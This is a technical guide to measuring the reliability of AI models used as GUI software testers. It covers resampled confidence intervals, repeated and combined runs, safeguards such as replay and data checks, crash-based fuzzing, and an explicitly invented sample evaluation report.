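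Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage in a reading test made the standard errors about three times as large. The test's 9,622 questions therefore provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

With the results in hand, a team can skip the estimate of ρ and resample whole screens:

1. From a list of 100 screens, draw 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some screens will appear twice and others not at all.
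2. Keep all the clicks from each drawn screen, including repeated runs, and calculate the error rate.
3. Do this 10,000 times and sort the rates.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Yuan and colleagues resampled pages in this way. A claim about several applications requires resampling whole applications, as Wang and colleagues did. In their benchmark, two DeepSeek models each found 26 of the 95 defects, but the interval was 21–33% for one and 17–39% for the other, whose results depended more on which apps were included.

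Resampling can be unreliable with little data. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from ordinary resampling were also too narrow in small evaluations, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for a related method. If the test finds no errors, every resample gives an error rate of zero. A cautious upper limit on the error rate is then three divided by the number of screens, which is 3% for 300 faultless clicks on 100 screens.

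### Repeating and combining runs

Repeated runs measure how much the tester varies, but they can't replace new items, because three runs of the same 200 clicks don't give 600 independent results. Miller advises averaging the runs for each item, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. For example, if the tester's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, four runs halve the variance of the score compared with a single run, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

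Lowering the temperature to get steadier results can make the measurement worse. Suppose a model picks the right button 60% of the time on one screen and 40% on another. At temperature 0, it may always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. Repeated runs agree more, but the score now depends more on which screens are in the sample. Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged, so a team should measure the tester at the temperature it will use.

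A team that has several runs can report everything that any run found, or only what most runs agree on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 tests should fail, and that one run catches 12 of them and raises 49 false alarms. The effect of two more runs depends on whether the errors are random or shared:

| Rule | Random errors: bugs caught | Random errors: false alarms | Shared errors: bugs caught | Shared errors: false alarms |
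|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 12 | 49 | 12 | 49 |
| Any of three runs | 19 | 140 | 14 | 67 |
| At least two of three | 13 | 7 | 13 | 40 |

In the last two columns, the tester misses six of the bugs and raises 40 of the false alarms every time. Accepting every report still adds false alarms but can't recover those six bugs. A majority vote removes the random false alarms but leaves the other 40.

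Repeated runs of real testers tend to miss the same defects, judging by results from GUITAR-Bench. Four combined runs of the cheap model GLM-5.3-Flash found 45% of the defects, slightly more than the 42% found by one run of Opus 5.5 in the same harness. But if every GLM run filed as many reports as the first, the four runs would have produced about 1,300 reports, compared with 383 from Opus.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining problem-solvers, puts a number on what shared errors cost a vote. If γ is the correlation between voters, n votes concentrate only as sharply as

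n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a γ of 0.3, three runs are worth 1.9 votes, and even a thousand runs are worth no more than 3.3.

Combining different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. These were not GUI tasks, but the same distractors also mislead different grounding models. If a team uses a second model, one from another developer is the better choice.

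### Safeguards and the errors they address

Most checks catch one kind of error and do nothing about the others, so the clean-build results should decide which ones to add.

| Safeguard | Extra cost | What it catches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay each report from a fresh start | One more run per report | Early screenshots, random slips | Mistakes that the tester repeats |
| Compare the clicked element with the test step | Very little per click, but needs the page structure | Clicks on a widget with a different name | Unnamed widgets, duplicates |
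| Check the stored data | Someone writes a check for each test | Misread screens, settings that were never saved | Display defects |
| Count only crashes as bugs | Sorting the crashes | Wrong verdicts by the model | Every bug that doesn't crash the app |

The false alarms of RippleGUItester, which compares software before and after a code change, give an idea of what each safeguard could achieve. Su and colleagues sorted all 171 by cause:

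| Cause | False alarms | Most relevant safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot taken too early, or a layout that varies between runs | 78 | Replay |
| The model misread the screen or imagined something | 47 | A data check, where the claim concerns data |
| Wrong location, failed action or mismatched replay | 26 | Comparing the clicked element |
| An intended change | 17 | A clearer written requirement |
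| Other | 3 | |

If replay had removed all 78 false alarms in the first row and no true reports, precision would have risen from 46% to 61%. Clicks that missed their element and actions that failed account for only 15 false alarms, or 9%. Such errors also made the tester miss bugs. In Firefox, it found 13 of 46 known regressions. Four of the 33 misses occurred because it performed the crucial steps in the wrong part of the interface, and two because it clicked in the wrong place.

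Replay has to start from the test step, because if the harness repeats the recorded coordinates, it also repeats the misclick and makes the false report look confirmed. Coordinates can also become outdated. In 11 of Su and colleagues' false alarms, a legitimate change had moved a widget, so the same click hit different things in the old and new versions.

A failed replay is weak evidence that a report is false. The tool in *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) turned only about half of 667 web bug reports into working browser steps, though it had to interpret other people's descriptions, which is harder than following the tester's own log. But even with the official reproduction scripts for 79 documented Android bugs, Demissie and colleagues reproduced only nine. Some scripts named elements that didn't match the app's, some stopped at permission pop-ups, and some needed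 servers that no longer existed. Reports that don't replay should therefore be kept separate and reviewed occasionally.

Data checks suit tests like the one for "Save". The harness reads the user's time zone from the server and compares it with "Lisbon", without using a model to read the page. Like WebTestPilot's assertions, the check can't distinguish a misclick from a bug, so it works best with a log of the clicked element. It also passes if the server stores Lisbon but the page displays London.

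### When page structure misleads

To check a click, the harness queries the browser for the element that received it, then compares that element's name and type with the test step. The model can still work from screenshots alone. An exact comparison distinguishes "Save" from "Save as template", which the model may confuse. If the element doesn't match the test step, the harness should mark the step as inconclusive and repeat it, without filing a bug.

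Salva and Taguelmimt wrote simple rules of this kind to check before an action. A click requires a link or button with the right name, and ticking a checkbox requires one that is still unchecked. Applying the same rules to the element that received the click would catch most misclicks on named widgets.

The page structure can be wrong or incomplete, though. Demissie and colleagues examined 3,831 widgets from Android apps and report that 34.9% had no text, 40.6% had no resource ID (the name that developers give a widget in the code) and 24.5% had neither. These shares add up to 100%, so the count may include only widgets that lacked text, an ID or both, in which case the shares among all widgets would be lower. Some widgets also shared an ID with others on the same screen, and some responded to clicks even though their "clickable" flag was set to false, because the container around them accepted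 the click.

A strict harness would reject correct clicks on such widgets. Before relying on the check, a team can run it on the clicks from step 3 that a person has confirmed as correct and count how many it rejects. If most of the rejected clicks are on icons without names, adding accessibility labels fixes the check and also helps people who use screen readers.

### Leaving the verdict to crashes

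VLM-Fuzz avoids most problems with verdicts by never asking the model to give them. A fixed search procedure explores an Android app screen by screen and calls the model (GPT-4o) only on complicated screens, where it suggests what to type or press. The phone's log shows whether the app crashed. A misclick does little harm, because a crash is worth investigating whichever button caused it.

Demissie and colleagues ran it on 80 apps from Google Play. It crashed 50 of them, but when they read the logs, they found real bugs in only 12 apps, which had 52 different crashes between them. The other crashes happened because apps shut down on purpose when they detected an emulator, or because the tool had opened an internal screen without the data it needed. A person or a set of rules therefore has to determine whether a crash is a real bug.

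Eight months later, they repeated the crashing tests on new versions of 11 of the 12 apps. Ten of the original 43 crashes in those apps recurred, and 19 new ones appeared. They conclude that developers had fixed most of the other 33, although a changed interface could also have kept an old test from reaching its bug.

On five apps chosen at random from those that needed the model, it raised the average share of code lines executed from 36% to 41%, a useful but modest gain. Like Monkey, the method misses every bug that doesn't cause a crash.

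### Matching the role to the measured errors

The same tester can be good enough for one job and unsafe for another. Each job has one error that matters most, and a team should judge the tester by the upper end of the confidence interval for that error's rate, not by the observed rate.

| Role | Error that matters most | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest bugs to a person | False reports | Use it while the bugs found justify the reading time |
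| Sort reports | Real bugs ranked low or thrown away | Let it change the order but keep every report |
| Block a release | False alarms | Let a person lift the block after seeing the evidence |
| Approve a release without review | Missed bugs, lucky passes | Restrict it to changes where a missed bug does little harm |

A model's errors matter least when it only suggests bugs for people to review. If one report in three is real and each takes ten minutes to read, reviewers spend half an hour per real bug. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application.

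Using the tester to sort bug reports is also harmless if it only changes the order in which people read them. If it discards reports, each real one it wrongly discards is a missed bug. A tester that wrongly discards five of 100 known real reports could have a true error rate of 2% to 11% on such reports, so someone should keep reading a sample of the ones it discards.

A tester that can block releases needs a far lower false-alarm rate than most teams would guess. With 200 tests and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test, 63% of correct builds would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Reducing that to 5% would require a rate of about 0.026% per test, and confirming that rate would take nearly 12,000 tests on correct builds without a false alarm. Automatic blocks are easier to defend for crashes and failed data checks, provided the tester followed the right steps.

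Approving a release without review is the hardest role to justify. If the tester catches all 60 seeded defects, the team can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester must catch 300 without a miss. The seeded defects must also resemble the bugs that developers introduce. If a release contains three bugs and the tester catches each with a probability of 80%, at least one gets through 49% of the time. A team might accept that risk for a change to help-page text, but not for a payment form.

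### A sample report

Everything in this report is invented, including the application. The intervals are real calculations from the invented counts.

| Item | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Application | Pinecourt, a web application for booking meeting rooms |
| Proposed role | Run 120 written tests every night and block the release if one fails |
| Set-up | Model A, fixed version; harness 2.3; prompt 7; window of 1,280 × 800 pixels; default temperature; wait of 3 seconds, or 20 before a failing verdict |
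| Verdict rule | A test fails only if the failure recurs from a fresh start |
| Ordinary clicks | 300 widgets on 100 screens; 9 wrong outcomes (3.0%, interval 1.4–6.2% with ρ = 0.2); 6 on another widget, 3 on the background |
| Missing widgets | Refused 24 of 30 impossible instructions (80%, interval 63–90%) |
| Clean build | 9 tests failed at first and 4 failed again; one was a real bug, which leaves 3 false alarms in 119 correct tests (2.5%, interval 0.9–7.2%) |
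| Seeded build | Caught 33 of 40 defects (83%, interval 68–91%); of the 7 misses, 1 not reached, 2 not triggered, 4 seen but accepted |
| Repeated runs | Same verdict in all three runs for 112 of the 120 clean-build tests |
| Audit of passes | In 2 of 60 passes, the tester had clicked a different widget from the one in the test (3.3%, interval 0.9–11%) |
| Expected precision | 40% if 2% of tests should fail; 19–65% across the false-alarm interval |
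| Decision | Do not block releases automatically, because about three false alarms a night would stop almost every build. Send failures to a person each morning. Do not approve releases without review |
| Next changes | Compare the clicked element with the test step; add data checks to the booking tests |
| Repeat the evaluation | After any change to the model, prompt or harness, or a redesign of the booking form |
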